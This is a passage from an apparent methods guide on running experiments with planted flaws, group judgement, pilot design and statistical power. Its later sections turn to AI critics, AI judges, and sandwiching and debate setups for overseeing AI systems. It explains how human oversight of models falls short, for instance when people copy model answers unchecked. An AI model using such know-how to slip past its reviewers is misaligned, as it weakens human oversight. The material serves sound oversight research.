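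Finally, independent experts read both versions without knowing which is which. They should find nothing wrong with the clean version and only the planted error in the other. Khanbayov and Kurban decided in advance to drop any dataset in which fewer than 95 per cent of the alterations were valid, and dropped one that reached only 70 per cent after seven rounds of repairs. People checked 50 items from each of their two main datasets and found no invalid ones, but the true fault rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. Participants may therefore find errors that nobody planted. When a participant reports one, experts who don't know that participant's condition should judge whether it is real. If it is, the experimenter should correct the answer key for everyone.

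### Scoring flawed and sound items together

Two panels can have the same overall accuracy but miss different numbers of flawed reports. Suppose each panel reviews 20 flawed reports and 20 sound ones. The first flags 14 of the flawed reports, a hit rate of 70 per cent, and 5 of the sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 25 per cent, so it judges 29 of the 40 correctly. The second flags 19 flawed reports and 10 sound ones, and also judges 29 correctly. But the first panel misses six flawed reports, while the second misses only one.

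Signal-detection theory separates how well reviewers can tell flawed work from sound work and how readily they object. It assumes that each item looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, that flawed items look more suspicious on average, and that the reviewer flags everything above some threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed and for sound items, measured in standard deviations. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

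*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For the first panel,

*d*′ = *z*(0.70) − *z*(0.25) = 0.524 − (−0.674) = 1.20

A panel that cannot tell flawed from sound work scores 0. The second panel scores 1.64, so it is better at telling them apart although its accuracy is the same. The threshold has its own measure, called bias:

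*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

This is 0.08 for the first panel, which means that it hardly leans either way. The second panel scores −0.82, because it objects readily.

The formula gives no finite *d*′ if a panel flags all the flawed items or none of the sound ones, because *z* is infinite at 0 and 1. Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, used a standard correction, adding 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of items of each kind. The correction would lower the first panel's *d*′ from 1.20 to 1.13. The experimenter should apply it to every panel, not only to those with perfect scores.

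Half the reports in this example are flawed, which is convenient for an experiment but unlikely in most real work. Suppose the first panel reviews 1,000 reports, of which 2 per cent are flawed, with the same hit and false-alarm rates. It will flag 14 of the 20 flawed reports and 245 of the 980 sound ones. Only 14 of its 259 flags, or about 5 per cent, will be right, compared with 14 out of 19 in the experiment. The panel will be 75 per cent accurate overall, but it would be 98 per cent accurate if it approved every report unread.

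Real reviewers might not keep the same rates, because someone who has read fifty sound reports in a row may raise their threshold for reporting a flaw or stop reading carefully. An experiment in which half the items are flawed cannot show whether this happens.

A panel can also flag a flawed report for the wrong reason, for example by complaining that 120 patients is too few while missing the wrong percentage. The false-alarm rate gives a rough idea of how common this is. Suppose the first panel really finds a share *f* of the planted errors, and raises mistaken objections to a quarter of the remaining flawed reports, as it does with sound ones. Then

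*f* + 0.25(1 − *f*) = 0.70

which gives *f* = 0.6. The panel would have found 12 errors and flagged two more flawed reports by luck. To count such cases directly, the experimenter should ask for the location of the error and an explanation, and score these separately from the verdict.

### Errors that journal reviewers miss

In an experiment reported in 1998, Fiona Godlee of the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 responded. These reviewers noticed two of the errors on average. Nobody noticed more than five, and 16 per cent noticed none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no difference to how many errors they found.

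But the odds of recommending rejection were about half as high among reviewers who did not know the authors' names, though the 95 per cent confidence interval extended to no difference. If the difference is real, something other than the errors reviewers found influenced their recommendations, which is another reason to score error detection and recommendations separately.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers in turn to 607 BMJ reviewers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors in method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers were trained between papers, face to face or with a self-taught package, but the training had only a small effect. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, concludes that training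 may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

The error that reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with under 40 per cent of those who did not reject. Noticing it may have led them to reject the paper, or they may have decided to reject first and then listed more faults to justify the decision.

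These averages probably understate how well the reviewers would keep flawed papers out of a journal. An editor needs only one sound reason to reject a paper, and a reviewer who has explained that the randomisation was biased may see no point in listing eight more faults. But both experiments used papers with far more errors than an experimenter would put in a single item, so reviewers had many chances to notice something. Neither result includes a false-alarm rate, so we cannot tell from the number of errors found whether the better reviewers were more perceptive or just raised more objections.

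Journals usually consult several reviewers, who may notice different errors. If each of three reviewers had the same 28.7 per cent chance of finding each of nine major errors, they would find 5.7 between them on average. But some errors are easier to see than others. If each reviewer instead had a 62 per cent chance of finding each of three errors and a 12 per cent chance of finding each of the other six, three reviewers would find only about 4.7 between them, because they would often find the same easy errors. One reviewer would find 2.58 on average in either case.

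### Whether reviewers find more by meeting

Software engineers have studied this question since the 1990s. In a traditional inspection, several people read a program or its specification alone and then meet to discuss it. If members recognise a fault as soon as somebody points to it, then "truth wins" should apply and the team should end up with every fault that any member found. The meeting is worth holding only if the team finds more faults than its members had already found between them.

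McCarthy, Porter and colleagues (1995), in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, describe two studies at the telephone company AT&T with conflicting results. In Lawrence Votta's study of 20 design inspections, only about 5 per cent of the faults were first found at the meeting. In a later study of more than 100 code inspections, the average was 33 per cent, although at many meetings the inspectors found nothing new.

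Part of the explanation may be that developers prepared in different ways. Some searched for faults on their own and used the meeting to report them, while others read the code only to become familiar with it and began searching at the meeting. McCarthy and colleagues also checked notes on 40 per cent of the code inspections. Only 30 per cent of the faults first found at those meetings had emerged during or just after a visible discussion. Reviewers may have found many of the others because the meeting made them look again.

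They therefore designed an experiment in which some teams spent the meeting time on a second solo search. Twenty-one graduate students in teams of three each inspected two specifications, for a car's cruise control and for a system that monitors water levels. All teams spent up to two and a half hours on each of two phases:

| Method | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and inspection | Read alone without recording faults | Meet to find faults |
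| Detection and collection | Search alone | Meet to collect faults and find more |
| Two rounds of detection | Search alone | Search alone again |

The researchers used faults that were already in the documents or that they had accidentally introduced when adapting the documents, rather than planting any. They found 42 in one specification and 26 in the other. These faults are more realistic than planted ones, but the researchers could not be sure they had found them all, and they had no fault-free version for comparison.

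In a summary on a University of Maryland website, Adam Porter reports the results for these students and for 27 professional developers who took part later. Teams that never met found more faults than teams that did, entirely because they found more new ones in the second phase. But meetings reduced the number of false reports. Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, obtained a similar result with 24 groups of three. Their groups did not find significantly more faults when they met, and meeting took more effort, but it significantly reduced false reports. Porter and Johnson (1997), in *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, reanalysed the two sets of experiments together and found striking similarities.

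Other researchers compared what members had found before a meeting with what the team reported afterwards. In *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance*, 31 teams inspected a requirements document. Their final reports contained significantly fewer faults of every class than their members' pooled lists, so the teams lost more faults at their meetings than they gained. "Truth wins" therefore failed even though a member who had found a fault could point to the exact line. *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles on defect detection performance*, a thesis on reviews of COBOL programs, reports that groups beat the average individual but not the pooled lists. These groups, too, filtered out false reports.

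When an experimenter pools all the reviewers' reports, the result includes their mistakes. The table shows how three reviewers with the hit and false-alarm rates from the earlier example would perform as a group under different rules for combining their verdicts, assuming they judged independently.

| Rule for flagging a report | Flawed reports flagged | Sound reports flagged | *d*′ | Flags that are right when 2% of reports are flawed |
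|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 70% | 25% | 1.20 | 5% |
| Any of the three objects | 97% | 58% | 1.73 | 3% |
| At least two object | 78% | 16% | 1.80 | 9% |
| All three object | 34% | 2% | 1.75 | 31% |

The last three rules are about equally good at telling flawed from sound reports, but they set very different thresholds. If only the flaws found were counted, the first of these rules would look very successful. In Porter's experiments, the teams that met found fewer faults and made fewer false reports, possibly only because they set a higher threshold. In Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment, the groups found about as many faults with fewer false reports, which suggests that meeting helped them tell faults from harmless passages. It is hard to be sure, because calculating *d*′ requires a false-alarm rate, and nobody can count the places in a 30-page specification where a reviewer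 might have raised a mistaken objection. Using separate short items, each either flawed or sound, avoids this problem.

### Groups that judge lies and false news

An experimenter can create a known falsehood without editing anything by asking some people to lie. In their meta-analysis *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (2006), Bond and DePaulo found that people with no special training correctly classify 54 per cent of statements, recognising 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies. If one judge had these rates, *d*′ would be about 0.20. Because people do better on truths, their accuracy depends on how many lies the experimenter includes. It is 54 per cent when half the statements are lies, but at the same rates it would be about 60 per cent if one in ten were. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses that meta-analysis and discusses the implications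 of the even split that nearly all such studies use.

Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley had individuals and groups of three watch videos and decide whether the speaker was lying. According to Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village*, groups in the first experiment were right 61.7 per cent of the time and individuals 53.6 per cent. Most of the difference arose because groups caught 63.9 per cent of the lies and individuals only 51.2 per cent. If half the statements were lies, these figures imply a *d*′ of roughly 0.6 for groups and 0.2 for individuals, so groups were better at telling lies from truths, not just more suspicious. Nominal groups, formed by pooling three people's separate opinions, were right only 54 per cent of the time, so pooling cannot explain the advantage. Klein and Epley attribute it to members sharing different kinds of information, but people may also have watched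 more attentively when they knew they would have to discuss the video.

The advantage has not appeared in every study. Hamlin and colleagues cite one in which pairs did no better than individuals, and another in which groups of three to six did not do significantly better. The second study used only two speakers. In their own experiment, Hamlin and colleagues had 250 people judge 16 written accounts of holidays, half of them invented. After each judgement, most participants read the verdicts and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 earlier participants and could revise their answer. A control group read a short summary of the account instead.

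Accuracy rose from 64.6 to 66.6 per cent across all conditions, and participants who saw more opinions did not do significantly better. The difference in improvement between the control group and people who had read one other opinion just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051), so some of the gain may have come from having a second look. *Thinking together* describes a study of false news stories with the same kind of control, in which small-group discussion improved people's judgements more than extra time to think alone.

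In software inspections, by contrast, a second solo search was at least as good as a meeting. This may be because the faults are scattered over many pages, and three people can check more pages by reading on than by talking. A news story or a holiday anecdote is short enough for everyone to read in full, so members can help each other only by exchanging reasons. If this explanation is right, discussion should be most useful after separate readers have pointed out the suspicious passages.

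When the planted flaw is a lie, the experimenter can check the group's verdict but can rarely tell whether the reason for it was good, because a wholly invented account of a holiday, for example, has no particular faulty line to point to.

### AI critics that point out errors

An AI model can also read the work first and point out possible flaws to the reviewers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, which relied partly on planted flaws. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by an AI model and described each bug. The researchers then trained another model to write critiques of code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and made fewer false reports. Similarly,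 discussion in inspection meetings was better at removing false reports than at finding new faults.

The models of 2024 are far out of date, so those rates are a poor guide to what a current critic would add. A follow-up study should measure what happens when the critic is wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Gemini's help was associated with lower accuracy on the questions that Gemini itself got wrong. An experiment with planted flaws can create such cases deliberately. Some flawed items would come with a correct critique and others with a critique that missed the error or blamed the wrong passage, while some sound items would come with a false objection.

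A critic's false objections matter more as flaws become rarer. Suppose a critic objects to 95 per cent of flawed programs and 10 per cent of sound ones. If 2 per cent of programs are flawed, about five in six of its objections will be false, and reviewers will spend most of their time deciding which objections to ignore. The experimenter should therefore compare reviewers who have the critic's help with reviewers working alone and with the critic alone. If the assisted reviewers do better than the unassisted ones but worse than the critic, they would be better off accepting the critic's verdicts. This applies to a critic whose only job is to find errors, not to a debater with a side to defend.

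### Flaws that reviewers overlook and flaws they cannot see

The BMJ reviewers in the experiment by Schroter and colleagues missed about 70 per cent of the major errors. They may have overlooked errors they would have recognised at once if shown them, or they may not have known enough to see anything wrong. More careful reading would help only in the first case.

Khanbayov and Kurban studied a similar ambiguity in AI judges. Suppose a chart has a bar at 40, and a written analysis wrongly puts it at 60. The judge should reject the analysis. The researchers then redraw the bar at 60 and leave the text alone, so a judge that uses the chart should now accept it. Their score for this test is

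*V* = (share of verdicts that change after the edit) − (share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the picture)

A judge scores 0 if it ignores the picture, but also if it looks at the picture and fails to register the edit. To tell these cases apart, the researchers ran a second test with the original picture. They gave the judge the correct analysis and the flawed one, and measured how often it rated the correct one higher (*G*). A judge that ignored the picture would do so no more than half the time, provided the wording didn't reveal which analysis was correct. If *G* is well above one half and *V* is near 0, the judge does use the picture, and *V* is low because it failed to register the edit.

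Under some further assumptions, the two tests also show how much more often the judge can read the original detail than the edited one:

*G* − *V* − (share of verdicts that change after harmless re-encoding)

For example, if *G* is 0.80, *V* is 0.45 and harmless re-encoding changes 5 per cent of verdicts, the difference is 30 percentage points.

The researchers tested nine models on four datasets. In 6 of the 36 combinations, *V* was below 0.20 even though *G* was above 0.5. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge responded to only about 54 per cent of the edits whose original detail it could read. In the most extreme case, Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision preferred the correct analysis on all 22 science questions but never changed its verdict when the picture changed. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers also found that, on this dataset, the cut-off between accepting and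 rejecting could hide changes in a judge's underlying score. A human reviewer's doubts can likewise grow without changing a yes-or-no verdict, so an experimenter should also ask for a rating.

These two tests cannot show whether a judge missed a detail or saw it but trusted its expectations more. If the judges are people, the experimenter can wait until they have given all their verdicts, then show them the relevant passages from each item they got wrong, such as the number of patients who improved and the stated percentage, and ask whether the two are consistent. Reviewers who now see the conflict had overlooked it, unless their notes show that they noticed it and decided it did not matter. Those who still see nothing wrong needed more knowledge or a better tool to find the flaw.

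Pointing to a passage strongly hints that something is wrong with it, and many people will agree. The experimenter should therefore ask the same question about matching passages from sound items and calculate *d*′ for these answers too. If *d*′ is close to 0, those reviewers could not recognise the flaw even when shown the passage, so their failure to find it is not evidence of how carefully they read.

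## Piloting a task, setting its difficulty and counting the groups needed

If every group solves a task, or none does, an experiment that compares two ways of discussing it will find no difference between them. A pilot can show this before the experimenter pays for a hundred groups. The pilot should start with people working alone, because groups are the most expensive part. Three people have to be free at the same time, and if one leaves, the data from all three may be useless.

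### Individuals first, then groups

Suppose a hidden profile has three options and is written for groups of three. The first stage of the pilot gives each information sheet to people who work alone. A third of them would choose the best option by guessing, so fewer than a third should choose it, and a good target is 20 per cent or less. If 40 people read each of the three sheets and 6 of each 40 (15 per cent) are right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for each sheet runs from about 7 to 29 per cent. The whole interval is below a third, so all three sheets mislead. With 20 readers per sheet and 3 of them right, the interval would run from 5 to 36 per cent, which includes a third, so the readers might have been guessing.

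At the second stage, other individuals receive all the facts. At least 80 per cent should answer correctly, the same threshold that Li and colleagues set for the AI agents that screened HiddenBench. If 32 of 40 people succeed, the task just passes, although the true rate could be anywhere from 65 to 90 per cent. If only half succeed, the experimenter should ask those who failed for their reasons and fix the facts or the answer key before recruiting any groups.

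A few groups then try the task under the ordinary rules of discussion. A success rate between about 30 and 60 per cent is a reasonable aim, since it leaves room for a new rule to raise or lower it. Ten groups are enough to show whether the instructions make sense and the time limit is fair, but they give only a rough idea of the success rate. If the true rate were 20 per cent, all ten would fail about 11 per cent of the time.

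The same order of stages works for other tasks. With a logic problem, people in the second stage see the solution and say whether they accept it. With planted flaws, they see the relevant passages. For planted flaws, *d*′ also replaces the percentage correct at every stage.

### Floors, ceilings and lucky guesses

A floor effect occurs when nearly all groups fail. In Greitemeyer and colleagues' experiment on having members argue for assigned options, groups solved 7 per cent of the hidden profiles. An experimenter would need about 300 groups per condition to detect a procedure that doubled this rate. At the other extreme, if 95 per cent of groups succeed in ordinary discussion, no procedure can raise the rate by more than five percentage points.

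The experimenter can then adjust the difficulty, for example by changing how many facts are shared. Any change to the facts can alter what individuals conclude, so the experimenter then has to repeat the first two stages.

Difficulty can determine whether groups seem more or less biased than individuals. Kerr and colleagues measure one kind of bias as the change in verdicts when people learn something they ought to ignore, such as a defendant's looks. Suppose such a fact raises individual votes to convict from 45 to 55 per cent, and groups of three decide by majority. Group convictions then rise by 14 points, from 43 to 57 per cent, so the groups are more biased than their members. If the evidence were stronger, the same fact might raise individual votes from 85 to 95 per cent. Group convictions would then rise by only 5 points, from 94 to 99 per cent, and the groups would look less biased.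 An experimenter who piloted only one of these cases would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

Some correct answers are luck. The correction for mysteries with three suspects extends to any number of options, *k*. If *P* is the observed success rate, the share who really solve the task is

*s* = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

With three options, the share of readers who solved the task is (3*P* − 1)/2. In the invented pilot, 80 per cent of fully informed readers were right, so about 70 per cent solved the task and 10 per cent guessed correctly. If everybody could rule out one option immediately, the guessers would choose between two, and the share of solvers would be only 60 per cent.

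For the readers with partial facts, the formula gives (0.45 − 1)/2, or about −28 per cent. A negative share is impossible, so these readers cannot have been guessing evenly. The sheets drew them towards a wrong option, as the experimenter intended. Readers who are guessing spread their answers evenly over the options, report low confidence and give reasons that mention no decisive fact.

### What to compare the groups with

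Suppose 4 of the 10 pilot groups choose the best option. Whether 40 per cent is a good result depends on what it is compared with. The table shows how well groups of three would have done without talking, calculated from the 15 per cent success rate of individuals with partial facts.

| Baseline | Rate in the pilot | What the experimenter can claim if groups do better |
|---|---|---|
| Average member before discussion | 15% | A group is a better choice than one member picked at random |
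| Majority vote on members' private answers | 6% | Discussion beats a vote |
| Best member before discussion | 39% | Some groups found an answer that none of their members had |
| Nominal group given the same time | Needs its own condition | Discussion beats the same hours of separate work |
| Fully informed individual | 80% | Groups did more than pool their facts |

The first comparison is easy to win, as the experiment by Hu and colleagues showed. The best member is a demanding standard, because only someone with the answer key knows who that is. Beating a majority vote is less impressive on a hidden profile than on most tasks, because the vote on a hidden profile is nearly always wrong.

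A nominal group controls for effort as well as for the number of people. Members of a real group answer once alone and again after thinking for ten more minutes, so people in the nominal group should also get to reconsider their answers. The experimenter also has to combine their answers in a way that suits the task. Hu and colleagues' groups thought of 1.6 times as many ways to categorise foods as the best person working alone, but three or six people working apart could well have thought of more between them. The same applies to a panel that lists the flaws in a document.

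The comparison with a fully informed individual matters most for practical advice. If one person with the complete file does better than a group of three who each have part of it, an organisation might do better to circulate the file than to hold a meeting.

### The share of the possible gain

The measure used earlier to compare discussion rules also works for a pilot. Discussion achieved this share of the possible gain:

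(after − before) / (full − before)

Here "before" is the success rate of individuals with partial facts, "after" is the groups' rate after discussion, and "full" is the rate with all the facts. In the invented pilot this is (40 − 15)/(80 − 15), or 38 per cent. Correcting for guessing would not change it, because the correction subtracts the same amount from all three rates and divides the results by the same number.

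The result depends on whose success rate is used as the "full" figure. If fully informed groups succeeded 95 per cent of the time, the share would fall to 25/80, or 31 per cent. Fully informed groups are the better standard for judging how well groups pool facts, because they get to talk, as the tested groups do. The experimenter should say which figure the calculation uses.

A pilot cannot estimate this share with any precision. If 4 of 10 groups succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from 17 to 69 per cent, which puts the share between 3 and 83 per cent. The share is also unreliable when "full" is close to "before", because a small error in either then changes the share greatly.

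### Why each group counts once

Members of a group hear the same arguments and usually end up agreeing. Alsobay and colleagues tested 281 groups of five, and 254 were unanimous. In such a group, the fifth member's answer adds almost no information to the first four. An analysis that treats all five answers as independent will therefore overstate the evidence, as the test in Massolo and colleagues' syllogism experiment probably did.

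If *ρ* is the correlation between the answers of people in the same group, then *N* people in groups of *r* are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*r* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. With 228 people in groups of three and a correlation of 0.9, that is 228/2.8, or about 81. The simplest remedy is to give each group a single score and to analyse the groups.

This means that experiments on groups yield little information for the time they take. Three people spend half an hour together, and the experimenter learns only whether they were right or wrong. A group that missed the answer by one fact scores zero, as does a group that never started.

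### How many groups

Suppose an experimenter wants to repeat Stasser and Stewart's comparison, in which 35 per cent of groups solved the mystery under one instruction and 67 per cent under the other. The usual aim is 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if the true rates are as expected. With a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of groups needed in each condition is

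*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. With rates of 0.35 and 0.67, *p̄* is 0.51. The first term in the square brackets is 1.96 × 0.707 = 1.386 and the second is 0.84 × 0.670 = 0.563. Their sum squared is 3.80, and dividing by 0.32² gives 37.1. The experimenter therefore needs 38 groups per condition, or 228 people in groups of three. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small samples, would require about 44 per condition.

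A difference of 32 points is large, and the number of groups rises steeply as the expected difference shrinks:

| Success rates | Groups per condition | People in both conditions, in threes |
|---|---|---|
| 35% and 67% | 38 | 228 |
| 35% and 55% | 96 | 576 |
| 35% and 50% | 170 | 1,020 |
| 35% and 45% | 376 | 2,256 |

Published differences may be larger than the true ones, because studies that happen to find large effects are more likely to be published. Córdova and colleagues found success rates of 33 and 57 per cent with 46 groups in each condition. If those were the true rates, an experiment of that size would find a significant difference only about 64 per cent of the time, and it would need 67 groups per condition for 80 per cent power. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

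The experimenter must also recruit more groups than the formula requires. Córdova and colleagues dropped 48 of 186 groups, mostly because somebody did not cast a final vote. At that rate, an experimenter who needs 76 usable groups should recruit about 103. Larger groups are more likely to lose a member. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of dropping out, 27 per cent of groups of three will lose somebody, compared with 41 per cent of groups of five. Dropout can also distort the comparison if it differs between conditions, since the groups that finish may be the more motivated ones.

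Using a graded score instead of pass or fail can reduce the number of groups needed. Suppose groups' performance follows a bell curve and a group succeeds when it passes some cut-off. Success rates of 35 and 67 per cent then correspond to averages 0.82 standard deviations apart. An experimenter who could measure performance directly would need 24 groups per condition instead of 38.

The graded score has to measure judgement, however. Alsobay and colleagues used pilot data to choose 70 groups per condition, enough for a 70 per cent chance of detecting a difference of two in the number of facts each group mentioned. The AI facilitator led groups to mention more facts but did not improve their choices. Better graded measures of judgement include the probability a group gives to each option and the number of short reports it classifies correctly.

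Giving each group several cases also helps. If a group attempts *m* cases and its results on them have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of groups needed is multiplied by

(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) / *m*

With four cases and a correlation of 0.3, this is 0.475, so each condition needs about 18 groups instead of 38. If good groups always succeeded and bad ones always failed, *ρ* would be 1 and the extra cases would not reduce the number of groups needed. Groups may also learn from the first case that members have different facts, which spoils the later cases as hidden profiles. Experimenters should therefore vary the order of the cases and analyse the first cases alone to see whether practice changed the result. Problems with planted flaws suit repetition better, because participants can know from the start that some items contain an error.

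### Why one case is not enough

An experiment with 38 groups per condition and one murder mystery can show only that an instruction helped groups solve that mystery. The effect might depend on one clue that is easy to overlook, so it might not occur with other mysteries.

Suppose a discussion rule raises success by 15 points on average, but its true effect varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 15 points. The experimenter has 100 groups per condition, and about half of all groups succeed. If all the groups work on one case, the experimenter would report a standard error of about 7 points, which reflects only chance differences between groups. As an estimate of the average effect across cases, the result has a standard error of nearly 17 points, and even an unlimited number of groups working on that case could not bring it below 15. Spreading the same groups over ten cases,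 with ten groups per condition on each, lowers the standard error to 8.5 points.

To sample cases well, the experimenter first decides which tasks the conclusion should cover. Hu and colleagues distinguish a general kind of task, such as assigning students to rooms, from particular versions of it, which vary in the number of students and the constraints. Ten murder mysteries would support a claim about murder mysteries, but to support a claim about pooling information, the experimenter would also need other kinds of case, such as job candidates and medical cases. The experimenter can then list the features likely to matter, such as the number of options, the number of decisive facts and whether those facts rule options out, and write cases that combine these features in different ways. Each case should appear in every condition, and the experimenter should assign groups to cases at random.

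The analysis should treat the cases as a sample from a larger collection, in what statisticians call a random-effects model. For a group *g* working on case *j*, a suitable model is

log-odds of success = *a* + *b* × rule + *u*ⱼ + *v*ⱼ × rule + *w*ₘ

with *m* standing for the group *g*. The "rule" is 1 for groups that use the new procedure and 0 for the others, and *b* is its average effect. The term *u*ⱼ allows some cases to be easier than others, *v*ⱼ allows the procedure to help more on some cases than on others, and the last term allows for better and worse groups when each group attempts several cases. Leaving out *v*ⱼ is the costly mistake, because the model then treats the effect as identical in every case and reports too small a margin of error. Two or three cases are too few to estimate how much the effect varies. Ten is a more sensible minimum, and pilot results for individuals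 can show which of them to discard.

### Participants who know the answer or ask an AI model

Some participants will have seen a published case before or heard the answer from a classmate. The experimenter can ask about this after the group has decided, making it clear that an honest reply will not affect payment. The experimenter can also use two versions of a case with different correct options. If groups given the second version start choosing the first version's answer unusually often, somebody has probably passed it on.

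Online participants can also ask a chatbot. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their records on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Of these users, 68 per cent had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but only 1 per cent of the 712,930 submissions were assisted. Five per cent of the users accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

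That figure may be too low for group tasks. People used ChatGPT more often in studies that took longer and paid more. About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector does not check. The histories left out other chatbots, which most of these workers also used. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke records from three Prolific studies in 2025, in which about 9 per cent of 928 participants submitted answers they apparently had not typed. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others.

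A group is more likely than one person to include someone who consults a chatbot. If 9 per cent of people do so, about 25 per cent of groups of three will contain at least one of them (1 − 0.91³). If all those groups then got the right answer, success rates of 35 and 67 per cent would become 51 and 75 per cent, and the experimenter would need 63 groups per condition instead of 38. This is close to the worst case, but it is realistic for a logic puzzle, which a current model can solve at once and explain to the other members. A hidden profile is somewhat safer, because a chatbot that sees only one member's sheet has the same misleading facts as that member. A document with a planted flaw lacks this protection, because any member can paste the whole text into a chatbot.

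The choice of platform matters because participants' use of AI seems to vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms in 2025 and suspected AI use by 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 84 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Programs that complete studies with no human involvement seem to be rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* puts them at 11 to 16 per cent on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 per cent on the other platforms, although Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific funded the study and built the detector. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures, with 6 to 41 per cent of participants on seven platforms failing AI tests, compared with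 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been careless humans.

Measures to prevent AI use help, but none is reliable. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no use at all, though the drop from 8 per cent could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use to roughly 28 per cent, but 29 per cent of the answers were then irrelevant or just "yes" or "no". *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text in an unprotected pilot. After the researchers blocked copying and added tests for bots, fewer than 5 per cent tried to copy or paste, but some people who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers. *The prospect of a fair outcome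 triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) points out that blocking copy and paste does little against somebody who consults a chatbot on a second device.

The safest option is to supervise groups in a room. For online studies, *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting in two stages and inviting only people who gave good data in an earlier study. Experimenters should also ask participants not to use AI, ask afterwards whether they did, and record pasting and switching between windows. Before collecting any data, they need a rule for excluding suspected users. The rule should exclude the whole group, because the other members have already heard the suspected user's arguments. To estimate how much damage a chatbot could do, experimenters can use the pilot to give a current model exactly what one participant would see, first the sheet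 alone and then the sheet with a transcript of the discussion.

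## Tasks used in experiments on AI debate

Experiments on AI debate need debaters who know more than the judge, and a third party who knows enough to say which debater was right.

### Sandwiching

The standard arrangement has a non-expert judge, a more capable AI system, and an expert reference for scoring both. Researchers call it sandwiching, because the system's ability lies between the judge's and the experts'. For example, someone without medical training might question an AI system about a surgical case, and surgeons would mark both the person's answer and the system's. An oversight method succeeds if it brings the judge's answers close to the surgeons' and gives the judge good reason to trust them. In practice, the reference is usually an answer key, which may come from specialists, people who have read a text that the judge has not seen, or automated tests of a program.

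In an early sandwiching experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either they or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and offered a less encouraging explanation, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. On questions of factual knowledge, people took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they didn't consult the model at all.

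A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. Working alone, the person knows 40 of the answers and guesses the rest, for a score of about 55. The model gets 34 of those 40 right and 36 of the other 60, for a score of 70. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, they score 76. If a better model also got all 40 right, the person's help would add nothing to its score, and the person would still not notice any of its mistakes.

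### Three ways to make the gap

| How the experimenter makes the gap | What the judge mainly has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a text from the judge | Recover a hidden fact from quotations and arguments | The debaters may have no greater skill than the judge, only access to the text |
| Ask about a field the judge doesn't know | Choose between two answers | Some judges know the answer, and others can look it up |
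| Use a weaker AI model as the judge | Decide between answers, or rule on one visible answer | Models may make different mistakes from people |

Withholding a text makes the task resemble a hidden profile, since the debaters have unshared information and the judge succeeds by getting them to reveal it. The experimenter can easily create the gap and control its size. But a person who reviews an AI system's program can often see every line and still not understand it, and quoting from the program won't help. The other two methods come closer to this situation but give the experimenter less control over the size of the gap.

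### The reading-comprehension experiments of 2022 to 2024

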